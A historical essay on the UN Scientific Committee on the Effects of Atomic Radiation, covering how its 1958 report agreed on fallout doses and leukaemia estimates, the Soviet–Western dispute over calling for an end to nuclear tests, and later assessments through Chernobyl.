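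UNSCEAR had a protection against bias that the ICRP lacked, because its members' governments openly disagreed. An American delegate inclined to play down fallout had to persuade Soviet and Indian scientists, whose governments wanted the tests to stop, to accept his figures, and they had to persuade him to accept theirs. Such checking works only on questions that divide the governments. Most of the fifteen wanted atomic energy for power, medicine or research, and many of their delegates had made careers in it, so shared optimism about its peaceful uses might have gone unchallenged. Historians who accuse the committee of bias have a stronger case on this point than they would if they claimed that one bloc had captured it.

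The committee later combined the two methods to some extent. For its 1994 report, a small group of consultants appointed by the Secretary-General first reviewed the evidence, the secretariat prepared working papers, and the national delegations discussed the papers. Experts not nominated by any government could therefore present findings to the delegates, and a government that disliked a finding had to send someone who could argue against it.

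## Agreeing on numbers: how the first report was drafted

In November 1957 the UN General Assembly asked the committee to finish its report as early as possible, so that governments would have it for a second conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy in 1958. The committee adopted the text at a five-day session in June 1958. The delegates had time to debate paragraphs in those five days but not to settle the science, so they must have agreed on most of the numbers before they arrived.

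### Putting national data on one scale

The committee numbered the papers it received. UNSCEAR's *List of reports submitted to the Committee* (1958) takes up 22 pages of the published report. Number 184 was a survey of fallout in the Netherlands, which had no seat on the committee. About a fifth of the papers came from the United States, as its delegate James Barco told the UN General Assembly in December 1958.

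These papers contained different kinds of measurements. One laboratory might report the strontium-90 in milk or rice, and another the amount in a child's bones or on a patch of ground. To connect these results, the committee expressed deposits on the ground in millicuries per square kilometre, and strontium in food or bone as a ratio to calcium. One "strontium unit" was a trillionth of a curie of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. Scientists could follow this ratio from the soil into food and then into bone.

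The committee also needed a common unit for doses. It used the rem, which adjusts the energy that tissue absorbs for the biological damage each kind of radiation does, so scientists can add up doses from different sources. One rem equals 10 millisieverts, and a millirem is a thousandth of a rem. The committee counted the dose to the reproductive organs over 30 years for genetic harm, and the dose to the bone marrow over 70 years for leukaemia.

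It also helped that many countries measured fallout in the same way. Barco said the United States had helped set up 94 monitoring facilities in 14 countries, analysed some 25,000 samples and trained people from ten countries. This made the results easier to compare, but it also meant that much of the world's data depended on American methods.

The Soviet Union supplied its own measurements. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee's *Report of the Sixth Session* (1964) reprints parts of the adopted text. According to these extracts, in mid-1957 the ground held about 8 millicuries of strontium-90 per square kilometre in both Japan and Britain, 4 to 21 in the United States, and 3 to 12 in the Soviet Union. Since the American and Soviet ranges overlapped, neither delegation had to argue that the other's laboratories were wrong.

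### Secretariat, specialists and plenary

Ray Appleyard, a biophysicist, headed a small secretariat in New York. His staff turned the national papers into drafts. Specialists from the delegations corrected the drafts, and the full committee then went through them paragraph by paragraph.

The specialists worked in separate groups. The physical group estimated how much radiation people received, and the biological group estimated what a given dose did to them. The published report kept this division. UNSCEAR's *Physical data* (1958) and *Somatic effects of radiation* (1958) are separate chapters, and the calculations are in long technical annexes. The committee combined the two kinds of finding only in the last chapter, to estimate how many people radiation might harm. Arthur Lall of India told the Assembly that no international document had contained such estimates before.

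The division probably made agreement easier. A Soviet physicist could accept a table of doses without conceding anything about cancer, and the biologists could leave the threshold question open without delaying the measurements. A delegate who disliked the final number of victims had to say which underlying figure was wrong, and other specialists had already reviewed those figures.

The United Nations paper *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958), which survives, shows how the secretariat and the specialists worked together. They wrote it to estimate the total harm from fallout over all future years, whereas the report's annex covered only the most heavily exposed generation. They used British, American, Japanese, Mexican and Dutch submissions, and filled some gaps with private communications from specialists. None of the paper's 22 references was to a Soviet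 source.

The paper was finished just before the June session, so the committee had too little time to study it. The members decided to publish it separately, with a note that they had not accepted it. Scientists could therefore use the numbers without any government having to endorse them.

The draft also kept changing until late in the process. In *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, the American mission told the State Department that the draft's casualty figures were tentative and that paragraph 54 of the conclusions had previously been paragraph 45. The members never fully agreed on that paragraph, which dealt with nuclear tests, but they adopted the scientific text unanimously. Rolf Sievert, now speaking for Sweden in the Assembly, attributed this unanimity to the strictly scientific nature of the discussions.

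### Wording that rivals could sign

The committee often avoided disputes by giving conditional estimates, each based on a stated assumption and often paired with an estimate based on a rival assumption. For example, it did not have to agree on a typical human diet, because it gave separate estimates for two diets. It estimated that fallout from the tests already carried out would give the bone marrow 160 millirem over 70 years in people who got most of their calcium from milk, and 960 millirem in people who got most of it from rice. The first figure relied on American and British data and the second on Japanese data.

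When the evidence didn't support a single figure, the committee gave a range. It said that the dose needed to double the natural mutation rate was probably between 10 and 100 rads per generation. (For the radiation in question, a rad is about the same as a rem.) A geneticist who estimated 30 rads and another who estimated 80 could both sign this.

The members also kept measurements apart from inferences. They could report the strontium on the ground in 1957 as a measurement, but they had to estimate how much would be in people's bones decades later, which depended on what happened to it in the soil. They assumed that water would not wash it out, and warned that this might make their estimates too high. When studies conflicted, they sometimes reported both results without choosing between them. For example, American radiologists seemed to die younger than other doctors, but British researchers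 had found no such effect.

Some passages admitted ignorance. The committee called knowledge of the effects of low doses "meagre" and said that nobody could yet estimate the effect of radiation on intelligence or length of life. It urged great caution because its figures might be too low, but added that they might also exaggerate the danger, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health* reported that August. Each side could therefore cite one of the two warnings in its favour.

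The report was carefully worded but not always consistent, so a government could quote whichever chapter suited it. In the chapter on genetics, the committee wrote that it was "accepted" that mutations increase in direct proportion to dose, even at very low doses. In the final chapter, it described the closely related idea that doses add up over time as a "present assumption", which rested on some theory and on limited experiments at relatively high doses.

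A better method than giving a wide range was to check whether a disagreement affected the result, because if it made little difference, there was no reason to dispute it. Specialists disagreed about how quickly strontium-90 came down from the stratosphere, with estimates from 7 to 20 per cent of the remaining amount each year. The working paper's experts chose 10 per cent. Radioactive decay destroyed another 2.5 per cent a year, so the share that reached the ground was 10 divided by 12.5, or 80 per cent. At the slowest rate the share would be 74 per cent and at the fastest 89 per cent. An almost threefold difference in the assumed rate therefore changed the total by only about a fifth. The experts also found that their assumption about how fast bone replaced its calcium made little difference to the average dose.

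### Counting the leukaemia cases

The working paper contains enough detail to follow one estimate from start to finish. If there is no threshold and the risk is proportional to dose, then:

cases = number of people × dose per person × risk per unit of dose

The experts assumed that one rem to the whole marrow would cause 1.5 cases of leukaemia a year per million people for 15 years, or 22.5 cases per million in total. They based the estimate on people who had received much larger doses. If the risk lasted for life instead of 15 years, the total would be about 2.3 times as high.

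They took the world's population as 3 billion, so one rem to everyone would cause 22.5 × 3,000 = 67,500 cases, and one millirem would cause 67.5.

The dose took more work. On average, the tests of 1954 to 1958 had put 4.25 millicuries of strontium-90 into the stratosphere each year for every square kilometre of the earth's surface. The effect of one such year can be worked out as follows:

- Some 80 per cent reaches the ground, or 3.4 millicuries per square kilometre.
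- A strontium-90 atom lasts 40 years on average, so over all future years the deposit adds up to 3.4 × 40 = 136 "millicurie-years".
- People live mostly in latitudes that receive about twice the world average, which raises this to 272.
- On a milk diet, each millicurie on the ground adds 0.15 strontium units to newly formed bone, for a total of 40.8.
- Each unit gives the marrow 0.6 millirem a year, or 24.5 millirem in all.
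- The experts halved this, mainly because an adult's skeleton takes up new strontium slowly, and got about 12 millirem per person.

Multiplying 12 millirem by 67.5 gives roughly 820 cases of leukaemia from one year of tests. On a rice diet, six times as much strontium reached the bone. If the whole world ate that way, the dose would be 73 millirem and there would be 4,920 cases. The true figure would presumably lie between these two estimates, since the committee regarded the diets behind them as the ends of the known range.

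The experts treated the tests of 1954 to 1958 as five such years. The table shows the total number of cases if testing stopped at different dates, calculated by multiplying their yearly figures. The last two columns show the highest average marrow dose that any one generation would get over 70 years, which is what matters if there is a threshold.

| Tests stop at the end of | Cases with no threshold, milk diet | Cases with no threshold, rice diet | Highest 70-year dose, milk diet | Highest 70-year dose, rice diet |
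|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4,100 | 24,600 | 0.08 rem | 0.5 rem |
| 1968 | 12,300 | 73,800 | 0.24 rem | 1.4 rem |
| 1988 | 28,700 | 172,200 | 0.5 rem | 3 rem |
| Never | 820 more each year | 4,920 more each year | 1.1 rem | 6.8 rem |

The experts could say only that a threshold might lie anywhere between 0 and 400 rem. Natural radiation, which counts towards the threshold, gives about 7 rem in 70 years. The most exposed marrow cells, which are almost enclosed by bone, might receive ten times the average dose from strontium, or 68 rem in the worst case in the table. The two doses add up to 75 rem.

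If the threshold were 400 rem, the number of cases would be zero in every row. With a threshold of 50 rem, people would still be safe if tests stopped in 1958. The most exposed cells in people on a rice diet would then receive about 12 rem, but endless testing could push some people over the threshold. A threshold below 7 rem would protect nobody, because natural radiation alone would exceed it. X-rays and local concentrations of fallout would further reduce the margin between dose and threshold.

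The experts chose the two assumptions because these gave extreme results, and did not claim that either was likely. They described the totals as "numbers that cannot be ruled out on the basis of present knowledge". A delegate could accept that description without believing any of the figures.

The committee used a cruder method in its own annex, assuming that everyone's bones contained as much strontium, relative to calcium, as their food. The working paper's experts called this an obvious overestimate, though probably not a serious one for the young. The annex put the dose from past tests at about twice the working paper's figure. In the draft that the American mission described, continued testing could cause between 2,000 and 30,000 cases of leukaemia a year on the most unfavourable assumptions. The upper figure is about six times the working paper's highest.

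### How Washington and Moscow used the figures

Sceptical and alarmed delegations could both accept the calculation. A sceptical delegation could point out that there might be no cases at all if there was a threshold, and that even without one, 4,100 cases among 3 billion people is a risk of about one in 730,000 for each person. An alarmed delegation could answer that 4,100 was the low estimate, and that every further year of tests might cause up to 4,920 more cases.

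The two superpowers emphasized different things in the adopted report. Barco told the Assembly that the report's dose table closely matched figures the US National Academy of Sciences had published in 1956, and stressed the wide margins of uncertainty. Valerian Zorin of the Soviet Union said that, according to the committee's findings, continued testing could cause 3,750,000 cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage in a single generation.

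Zorin's figure falls well within the range implied by the draft's estimates. Besides leukaemia, the draft gave 6,000 to 170,000 bone tumours and 1,000 to 120,000 major genetic defects a year. The three ranges add up to 9,000 to 320,000 cases a year, or 270,000 to 9.6 million over thirty years. But the summary of his speech mentions neither the lower estimates nor the possibility of a threshold, and without those conditions the figure was no longer the committee's finding.

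### What the ranges cost

A government could not learn from these estimates how many people its tests would kill. Estimates of leukaemia deaths from tests up to 1988 ranged from zero to 172,200. For genetic harm, the working paper estimated between 1,140 and 45,600 serious cases from one year of tests, a forty-fold range. It was so wide because the experts multiplied two uncertain quantities. The dose that doubles the mutation rate might vary by a factor of ten, and the share of births already affected by mutation by a factor of four. Each range was reasonable, but the combined range was wide enough to support almost any policy.

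The estimates were more useful for comparisons. If there was no threshold, ten more years of testing would do twice as much harm as five, whatever the true risk per rem. Health officials could likewise use the gap between the rice and milk diets to decide where to look first.

Splitting up the estimates could also hide what might be the largest part of the genetic dose from anyone who read only the casualty table. Nuclear explosions create carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that lasts for thousands of years. The experts calculated that carbon-14 from past tests would eventually give each line of descent 40 to 80 millirem to the reproductive organs, compared with 27 from all other fallout. They left it out of the table because most of the dose would arrive so far in the future, and they explained this openly.

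The admissions of ignorance deserve the most suspicion, because a statement that too little information is available can be true and still spare a government from having to supply it. The committee said that it had too little information about fallout at different distances from the test sites, although the governments that ran those sites were among its members. It estimated that radioactive iodine gave American thyroids about 5 millirem a year in 1955 and 1956, but expressly excluded areas next to the test sites. In 1997 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout from the Nevada tests had given the average American's thyroid about 2 rads, or roughly 2,000 millirem, mostly during the 1950s. The two estimates cover different periods, but the gap between them is far too large to be explained by that alone.

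### The estimates of 1962

The science in the first report soon came into question. In December 1958, six months after its adoption, Sievert told the Assembly that recent research cast doubt on whether small doses spread over long periods caused mutations in proportion to the dose. If leukaemia also began with mutations, he said, the long-term danger from small amounts of strontium and caesium might prove negligible. That month William Russell and his colleagues at Oak Ridge, an American government laboratory, reported that mice suffered fewer mutations when they received a dose slowly than all at once.

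But Sievert also said that Swedish scientists had measured radioactivity in the upper air at five times the previous maximum. Some fallout particles were radioactive enough to kill the cells they touched within hours. The committee therefore had reason to lower its estimate of the risk per rem while raising its estimate of the dose.

In 1959, according to the United Nations, a delegate told the General Assembly that the committee planned further work on fallout, food chains and the relationship between dose and effect. UNSCEAR published its second major report in 1962. At 442 pages, it was nearly twice as long as the first. By then, a pause in American, British and Soviet testing had ended. Little new debris had entered the stratosphere during the pause, so scientists could observe how quickly the existing debris left it. They found that much of it came down within a year or two, far sooner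 than assumed in the 1958 calculations.

This meant that people would receive the dose earlier, but it changed the total less. If half the strontium comes down in two years, about 93 per cent of it reaches the ground before it decays, compared with 80 per cent in the 1958 calculation, so the estimated dose rises by about a sixth. A much larger change came when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, with some of the largest explosions in history.

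The committee also changed how it presented the numbers. It adopted the "dose commitment", the total dose that a given set of tests will eventually deliver. The experts had used this measure in the paper that the committee had no time to accept in 1958. The committee also relied less on counts of possible victims and more on comparisons with natural radiation.

On the no-threshold assumption, the 1958 estimates were that a year of natural radiation would cause 6,800 cases of leukaemia and a year of tests would cause 820 on a milk diet, or 12 per cent as many. Doubling the risk per rem would double both numbers but leave the ratio unchanged. The size of the population would not affect the ratio either. Delegates who disagreed about how dangerous radiation was could therefore agree on the ratio, as long as they assumed that harm was proportional to dose.

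The 1962 report thus improved the estimates of dose more than those of harm. It was still unknown whether there was a threshold dose for leukaemia, and no one could calculate from a ratio how many people would fall ill.

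## Separating findings from recommendations: the 1955 mandate and the 1958 dispute over nuclear tests

The delegates who accepted the leukaemia estimates could not agree on what to write about the nuclear tests. The Soviet delegation wanted the committee to call for an immediate end to them. Most of the others thought that scientists could describe the harm, but that governments should decide whether to end the tests.

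The 1958 dispute was about the difference between a technical finding and a recommendation. A finding concerns what scientists have measured or estimated, or what they do not yet know, while a recommendation is advice to governments on what to do. The General Assembly had set up the committee to produce findings, and in 1955 it had rejected several proposals that would have expanded its work beyond that.

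### What resolution 913 (X) allowed

Most of the duties in the resolution were clerical. The committee was to collect governments' measurements, review the reports on biological effects, judge how useful each one was, and produce a summary with its evaluations by 1 July 1958. It could recommend standard methods for collecting samples and counting radioactivity, but it had no authority to recommend exposure limits, treatments or policies.

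The Soviet Union had asked for much more. At the UN General Assembly on 3 December 1955, Vasily Kuznetsov listed what the sponsors had left out. He wanted the Assembly to urge states to keep working for a ban on atomic and hydrogen weapons, with an end to test explosions as a first step. That appeal would have come from governments, with no involvement from the scientists. The United States had answered that such matters belonged to the Disarmament Commission, a separate UN body. Brazil's delegate told the General Assembly's First Committee that drawing conclusions before more research might lead to "dangerous speculation and misconception".

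Kuznetsov also wanted the committee to collect and circulate information on radiation protection and the treatment of radiation sickness. Pierson Dixon of Britain objected that the World Health Organization and the International Labour Office were already dealing with both. Kuznetsov had the stronger argument. He pointed out that other bodies, including the ICRP, were already studying radiation, and nobody had treated that as a reason not to create the new committee.

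The refusal probably still helped the committee. Work on protection leads quickly to exposure limits, and setting a limit requires deciding how much harm is acceptable. *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation* (Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager, 2025) reports that the professional committee that set American standards began in 1946 to write of a "permissible" dose instead of a "tolerance" dose, implicitly acknowledging that no level of exposure could be certified as safe. If UNSCEAR had been required to recommend a permissible dose of fallout, its American and Soviet delegates would have been negotiating over the tests at every session.

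### India's collective evaluation

India's request seemed smaller but proved more important. The sponsors' draft asked the committee only to judge the usefulness of each report, while V. K. Krishna Menon wanted it to evaluate the reports collectively and state what they showed together. Under the draft, the committee could have reported that a Swedish survey of milk and an American study of bomb survivors were each sound, but it could not have combined them to estimate how many people fallout would make ill.

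Dixon was opposing this amendment when he made his remark about how hard it was to get even one country's geneticists to agree. He thought the first task was to bring out the facts. He may also have had an unstated reason. Britain was preparing to test its own hydrogen bomb, which it did in 1957, and critics would have found separate national reports harder to use against it than a single verdict.

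His scientific argument was weaker than it sounded. The Federation of American Scientists' *Report on Radiation Hazards* (1956) noted that prominent geneticists, working independently, had narrowed the uncertainty to a factor of ten, and that much of their apparent disagreement came from presenting their results in different terms. In June 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Medical Research Council published separate reports that largely agreed. A factor of ten is still a lot, but the geneticists' disagreement did not prevent a collective evaluation. The committee later gave a range of exactly that width for the dose that doubles the mutation rate.

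India's amendment did not get into the resolution, but the committee evaluated the reports collectively anyway. The Assembly had asked for a summary, and nobody can honestly summarise conflicting reports without judging between them or explaining why that is impossible. The American description of the committee's task had also become broader. At the United Nations' *First Committee, 894th Meeting* (1957), James Wadsworth, whose government had helped write the 1955 text, described it as "collecting, reviewing, evaluating and publishing" reports from governments. The last chapter of the 1958 report, which included casualty estimates, was a collective evaluation. Yet the account of that December's debate prepared for the UN General Assembly still described the committee's task as "collating" information.

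Governments seem to have been content with this. In the December debate at the UN General Assembly, India, France, South Africa and the Soviet Union all wanted the committee to continue on its existing terms. Valerian Zorin of the Soviet Union called those terms "fully adequate", three years after Kuznetsov had listed their serious weaknesses. Zorin also opposed adding an international monitoring service or laboratory, which he said would divert the committee from its important tasks.

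### The Soviet draft

By then the Soviet Union had tried and failed to get the scientists, rather than the Assembly, to call for an end to tests. It had finished a series of tests in March 1958 and announced that it was suspending testing, while the United States began a long series in the Pacific at the end of April. An immediate halt would have interrupted the American programme but required nothing new of the Soviet Union that summer.

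The Soviet draft for the last chapter had the committee call for the "immediate cessation of test explosions of nuclear weapons", as the N.Z. Press Association reported when the text came out. Czechoslovakia's delegate, Václav David, had already argued for such a call at the United Nations in November 1957. He cited an estimate by British scientists that the tests so far had put 50,000 people in serious danger of bone cancer, and one by the chemist Linus Pauling that tests were responsible for a 1 per cent increase in the number of children with mental disabilities or deformities. His main argument, which did not depend on either figure, was that it was contrary to the tradition of scientific progress to increase the risk from a harmful agent before anyone fully knew its effects. By that reasoning, even the committee's admissions of ignorance were reasons to stop testing.

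But even if every test does some harm, it doesn't follow that the tests should stop, because their benefits might justify the harm. In 1958 the supposed benefit was military. American officials believed that new weapons helped deter a Soviet attack. They may have been wrong, but radiologists had no special knowledge of deterrence.

Western delegations therefore regarded the Soviet wording as policy. Rolf Sievert of Sweden told the Assembly that the disagreement had mainly concerned the committee's terms of reference and had not affected its unanimity on the science. Scientists outside the committee separated science from policy in much the same way. In its study of fallout, the FAS concluded that people could legitimately interpret the same facts in apparently conflicting ways when judging the size of the hazard. It thought that governments should give fallout moderate weight when deciding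 about tests, but had to decide primarily on other grounds.

Still, not everyone expected the scientists to report only facts. One delegate told the UN General Assembly in November 1957 that the committee's report would no doubt serve as a basis for UN measures.

### How the fifteen voted

Belgium drafted a compromise, which became paragraph 54 of the last chapter. In footnotes to the published report, the committee recorded how its members had voted on two texts it did not adopt. One was the Soviet draft. The other, from India, would have declared that nuclear tests were the main current source of the rise in worldwide contamination.

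| | Soviet draft | Indian draft |
|---|---|---|
| For | Czechoslovakia, Soviet Union, United Arab Republic | Brazil, France, India, Japan, United States |
| Against | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Mexico, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States | Argentina, Australia, Mexico, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Abstained | Belgium, India | Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Soviet Union, United Arab Republic |

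The vote on the Soviet draft is a poor guide to who wanted the tests to go on, although it looks like an ordinary Cold War division. Nine of the ten countries in the American alliance system voted against the draft, and the tenth, Belgium, had written the alternative. But Japan, whose fishermen had suffered from the Bravo test, also voted no, as did Sweden. That autumn both countries joined Austria in sponsoring a resolution that hoped for the success of the Geneva talks on ending tests. It passed 52 to 9, with 19 abstentions, according to the US Mission to the United Nations (1958). Their votes in the committee fit Sievert's explanation better than they fit a wish for more tests.

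The Indian draft, a sentence that blamed the tests, produced a stranger result. The vote split equally between support, opposition and abstention, so the draft had no majority. It was hard to fault factually, since natural radiation was not rising and medical X-rays do not contaminate the environment. Yet the United States voted for it, Britain voted against it, and the Soviet Union abstained.

The delegates were probably comparing the draft with the other wording on offer. India's sentence identified the source of the contamination, while in Belgium's the committee also stated that ending it would be good for people. An American delegation that had to accept some mention of tests might well have preferred India's version, which a Soviet delegation that wanted a call for action would have found too weak. Britain's reasons are harder to guess, but the ten allied delegations did not vote as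 a bloc once the question moved from whether to demand an end to tests to how to describe them.

### What Washington thought it could get

Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had worried about the report for weeks before the June session. He first proposed that Washington change its public attitude to fallout. He wrote in the US Mission's *Telegram 1259 From USUN*, sent in early May 1958, that a policy of "always belittling hazards" had let the Soviet Union cast the United States as the apologist for fallout, and that the word "negligible" had become counterproductive. He wanted American officials to explain the genetic and other effects in plain language, deplore any damage that tests caused, publish worldwide fallout data promptly and regularly, and fully back the committee's scientific conclusions.

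Lodge thought candour would help the United States whatever the government decided about tests, partly because the Soviet Union might not really have stopped its own. He was not asking for an end to tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September.

By the middle of May, Lodge was more worried. The mission's next message on the subject in the State Department's published records lists passages that newspapers or hostile governments might quote without their qualifications, such as the one on the particular sensitivity of children and embryos. Lodge acknowledged that few of the facts were new and that many came from the American academy's 1956 report. But the academy had added qualifications about the security of the West, which a committee with Soviet members would never have accepted. Leaving policy out of the findings thus made them more awkward for Washington, because it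 also left out the American argument for testing.

Lodge's telegram repeated the verdict that the State Department had already given the mission, that Belgium's paragraph was the "best obtainable under circumstances in committee". The phrase suggests that Washington wanted a milder text but did not believe it could get one. The United States and its allies could outvote the Soviet draft, but Washington could not count on the allies' scientists to leave out the effect of tests on health. A report that ignored the subject would also have been hard for the Soviet delegation to accept.

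Lodge predicted that people inside and outside the United Nations would read the paragraph as a call to suspend tests on medical grounds, and he thought the possible American replies were weak. The United States could say that it was developing bombs that would not contaminate the environment, and that the committee itself recognised considerations besides health. It could argue that Western defence justified some radiation, but the military benefits were largely secret. If it stressed the uncertainty of the estimates, critics would answer that any error should be on the safe side. Lodge advised Washington to announce any move towards suspending tests before the report came out, or otherwise to have a constructive response ready.

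The two telegrams show that diplomats paid close attention to one paragraph and to the public reaction, but they give no sign of a campaign against the science. Lodge did not ask anyone in either telegram to change a dose or a casualty figure. However, these are only two messages, both from diplomats, and the Atomic Energy Commission had its own opinions and channels.

### The sentence in paragraph 54

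In the adopted paragraph, the committee described contamination from nuclear explosions as a growing addition to radiation levels worldwide. It said this contamination involved "new and largely unknown hazards to present and future populations", and that the people exposed could not control these hazards. The committee concluded that all steps to minimise the irradiation of human populations "will act to the benefit of human health". Its two examples were avoiding unnecessary exposure from medicine, industry and other peaceful uses, and "the cessation of contamination of the environment by explosions of nuclear weapons". It acknowledged that controlling these sources involved national and international decisions outside the scope of its work.

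The Soviet draft had called for an end to the explosions, while the adopted text described the benefit if contamination ceased. Its main sentence, whose subject is "all steps", is a prediction about health, and the text contains no instruction to governments to stop testing.

A country could also test nuclear weapons without causing much contamination. In September 1957 the United States had exploded a bomb in a sealed tunnel in Nevada and kept almost all the debris underground, where the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 would later drive most testing. A government that moved its tests underground could claim to have taken the step that the committee described. The Americans also hoped for a "clean" bomb, which would get most of its energy from fusing light atoms and so make less strontium-90. But neutrons from such a bomb would still turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, and Lodge warned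 in his first telegram that this gave the Soviet Union a propaganda answer to the clean bomb.

In its two examples, the committee wanted people to avoid "unnecessary" medical and industrial exposure, but it did not write of unnecessary contamination from tests. An American official could have complained that this assumed what the two sides were disputing, since his government thought its tests were necessary. The committee could have replied, with good reason, that the sentence concerned only health. The medical example needed the word "unnecessary" to be true, because an X-ray can save a patient's life and avoiding every X-ray would not benefit health. The word did not belong in the example about weapons tests, because they have no medical benefit.

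The scientific objection is more troublesome. The committee had left open whether leukaemia had a threshold, so a smaller dose might prevent no leukaemia at all. It nonetheless wrote, without qualification, that all steps would be beneficial. Its chapter on genetics supports that claim, because it implies that a smaller dose always means fewer harmful mutations. The reduction might be tiny, though, and a reader of paragraph 54 alone would learn the direction of the effect but not its size.

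### How people read it

The report went to the Secretary-General on 13 June 1958, and he released it on 10 August. The N.Z. Press Association's story from New York began by reporting that, according to the committee, stopping nuclear explosions would benefit human health. The headline in the Christchurch *Press* the next day was "Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health". Lodge had expected something like this coverage, which referred to stopping explosions rather than contamination and left medical exposure out of the headline.

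The coverage was fair enough as journalism. The article went on to give almost all of paragraph 54, including the acknowledgement about national and international decisions, and it listed each country's vote on both rejected drafts. Anyone who read to the end could see that the committee had considered calling for an end to tests and had voted not to, but many people would have seen only the headline.

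*International Activities* (1958), part of the US Atomic Energy Commission's quarterly account of its work, records that the Commission issued a favourable statement on the report. On 22 August, twelve days after the report's release, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate an end to tests, and to suspend American tests for a year from the start of the talks unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. Lodge had advised announcing the new policy before the release.

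The timing suggests that a conference of Western and Soviet-bloc experts in Geneva, rather than the committee, prompted Eisenhower's offer. On 21 August the conference finished a unanimous report on whether one side could detect the other's secret tests, and Eisenhower made his offer the next day. In June, by contrast, he had approved additional explosions for the Pacific series within days of the committee's adoption of its report.

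When the UN General Assembly's First Committee discussed UNSCEAR's report in December, delegates read it as supporting their own positions. Zorin said UNSCEAR had concluded that it was "imperative" to halt contamination by test explosions, and that the rejected Soviet draft had merely made the point "more forthrightly". He was wrong, because UNSCEAR had found that halting contamination would benefit health but had declined to call it an obligation. Arthur Lall of India was more careful. He said the report repeatedly emphasised the imperative need to reduce radiation levels, but he did not claim that it recommended an end to testing.

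James Barco of the United States relied on the half of the sentence that dealt with peaceful exposure, rather than the half Zorin used. He described the report as a guide for doctors, engineers and research workers. He expected more careful medical practice and better safety regulations, and said all governments now had a better basis for making their own evaluations. The summary of his speech does not mention weapons tests.

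The resolution that came from this debate endorsed neither reading, so governments holding either one could vote for it. Twelve of the fifteen members sponsored it, and the Soviet Union supported it. It commended the "unanimously adopted report" and urged all concerned to take note of the suggestions and views in it.

### Finding or recommendation?

The adopted sentence is arguably a finding, because its truth depends only on what radiation does to people. If biologists had shown that small doses were harmless to parents and their descendants, the sentence would have been false, whatever anyone thought about the arms race. It is also compatible with opposite policies. An American official who favoured testing could accept it, just as a transport minister can agree that a lower speed limit would save lives and still leave the limit alone. But the official could not have accepted the Soviet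 draft without admitting that his government was acting wrongly.

The opposing argument is that the committee implied a recommendation through its choice of which true statements to print. By the committee's reasoning, moving from a brick house to a less radioactive wooden one would also benefit health, but the committee did not mention it. It named the steps that people were already arguing about, and placed them after a remark that those exposed to fallout had no control over the hazard. That remark is also true, but its relevance is moral, since a dose does the same damage to a cell whether or not the person agreed to it. A reader who has just learned of a growing danger that its victims cannot escape and that someone could end hardly needs the committee to recommend ending it.

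Lindee and colleagues go further and doubt that separating science from politics can protect a body like UNSCEAR at all. In 2006 Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, called the committee's reports "impartial, dispassionate and scientific", praise they consider hyperbolic. In their account, experts and officials turned disputed questions of risk into technical matters even when the science was insecure, usually with little or no say for the people exposed. This criticism partly fits the 1958 dispute. The committee left the tests to "national and international decisions", which meant leaving them to the governments that were conducting them. The islanders of Rongelap and Utirik, who lived in a territory administered by the United States, had no government of their own to cast a vote.

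But the criticism does not show that the Soviet draft would have been better. That draft would have given the islanders no say either, and the American delegation could hardly have accepted a report that contained it. The committee would then have lost the agreed doses and casualty estimates, which were the most useful things it could offer opponents of the tests.

A body whose members share a purpose can recommend more freely. In October 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee on biology and medicine, of which Shields Warren had been vice-chairman the year before, advised the American government to continue testing. According to a newspaper report, *Atom Tests "Should Be Kept To Minimum"* (1957), the advisers found the harm "well within tolerable limits" but recommended holding tests to the minimum consistent with scientific and military needs. Calling the harm "tolerable"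 was a judgement about what the tests were worth. Americans advising the agency that built American bombs could agree on that judgement, but they would have had no chance of agreeing on it with Andrei Lebedinsky, the Soviet representative on UNSCEAR.

A finding can also affect policy without containing advice. The experts in Geneva concluded that it was "technically feasible" to set up a workable control system for a possible agreement to end tests, but they did not recommend such an agreement. The United States had made verification a condition of any lasting ban, so the finding removed one of its stated objections, and the president acted on it within a day. Paragraph 54 had no comparable effect because no government had promised to stop testing if scientists found that stopping would benefit health. Both superpowers already accepted that fallout might do some harm, and disagreed about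 whether testing was worth that harm.

On balance, the sentence was a finding, and an unusually pointed one. It probably went about as far as a committee with both superpowers on it could go. It made no recommendation, which had to come from governments. That autumn India, which had abstained on the Soviet draft in the committee, proposed a resolution with thirteen co-sponsors asking the General Assembly to call for an immediate end to nuclear tests. On 1 November 1958, the US Mission to the United Nations reported to Washington that the First Committee had rejected the resolution's key paragraph by 36 votes to 26, with 19 abstentions. India then withdrew the resolution.

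## When a delegation disagrees: Chernobyl, Fukushima and the war in Ukraine

In 1958 the committee printed each member's vote on the two rejected drafts. Later disagreements are harder to find, because the committee came to rely on consensus, under which a text passes if no member formally objects. A delegation can let through a conclusion it dislikes without readers of the published report knowing.

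Outsiders have to look for other signs of disagreement, such as a late report, a cancelled session or a delegate who talks to journalists. These signs can be misleading. Annexes that the committee approved in 2006 did not come out until July 2009, a delay it called "intolerable" in 2010, according to the United Nations summary of that year's debate. The members had already agreed on the text, and the secretariat put the delay down partly to a shortage of staff and unreliable funding.

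### The Chernobyl assessments

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and burned for about ten days. The committee published its first assessment of the accident in 1988. It depended on Soviet government measurements for the most contaminated districts. Soviet doctors supplied the case histories of plant workers and firefighters with radiation sickness, 28 of whom had died within months. Other governments reported the contamination in their own countries, so the committee could compare Polish figures with Swedish ones, but it had no similar check on how much radioactive iodine children in southern Belarus had drunk in milk.

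The committee estimated that the accident would give the world's population a total of about 600,000 person-sieverts, more than half of it outside the Soviet Union. (A total in person-sieverts is the sum of everyone's individual doses. If 1,000 people each receive 10 millisieverts, the total is 10 person-sieverts.)

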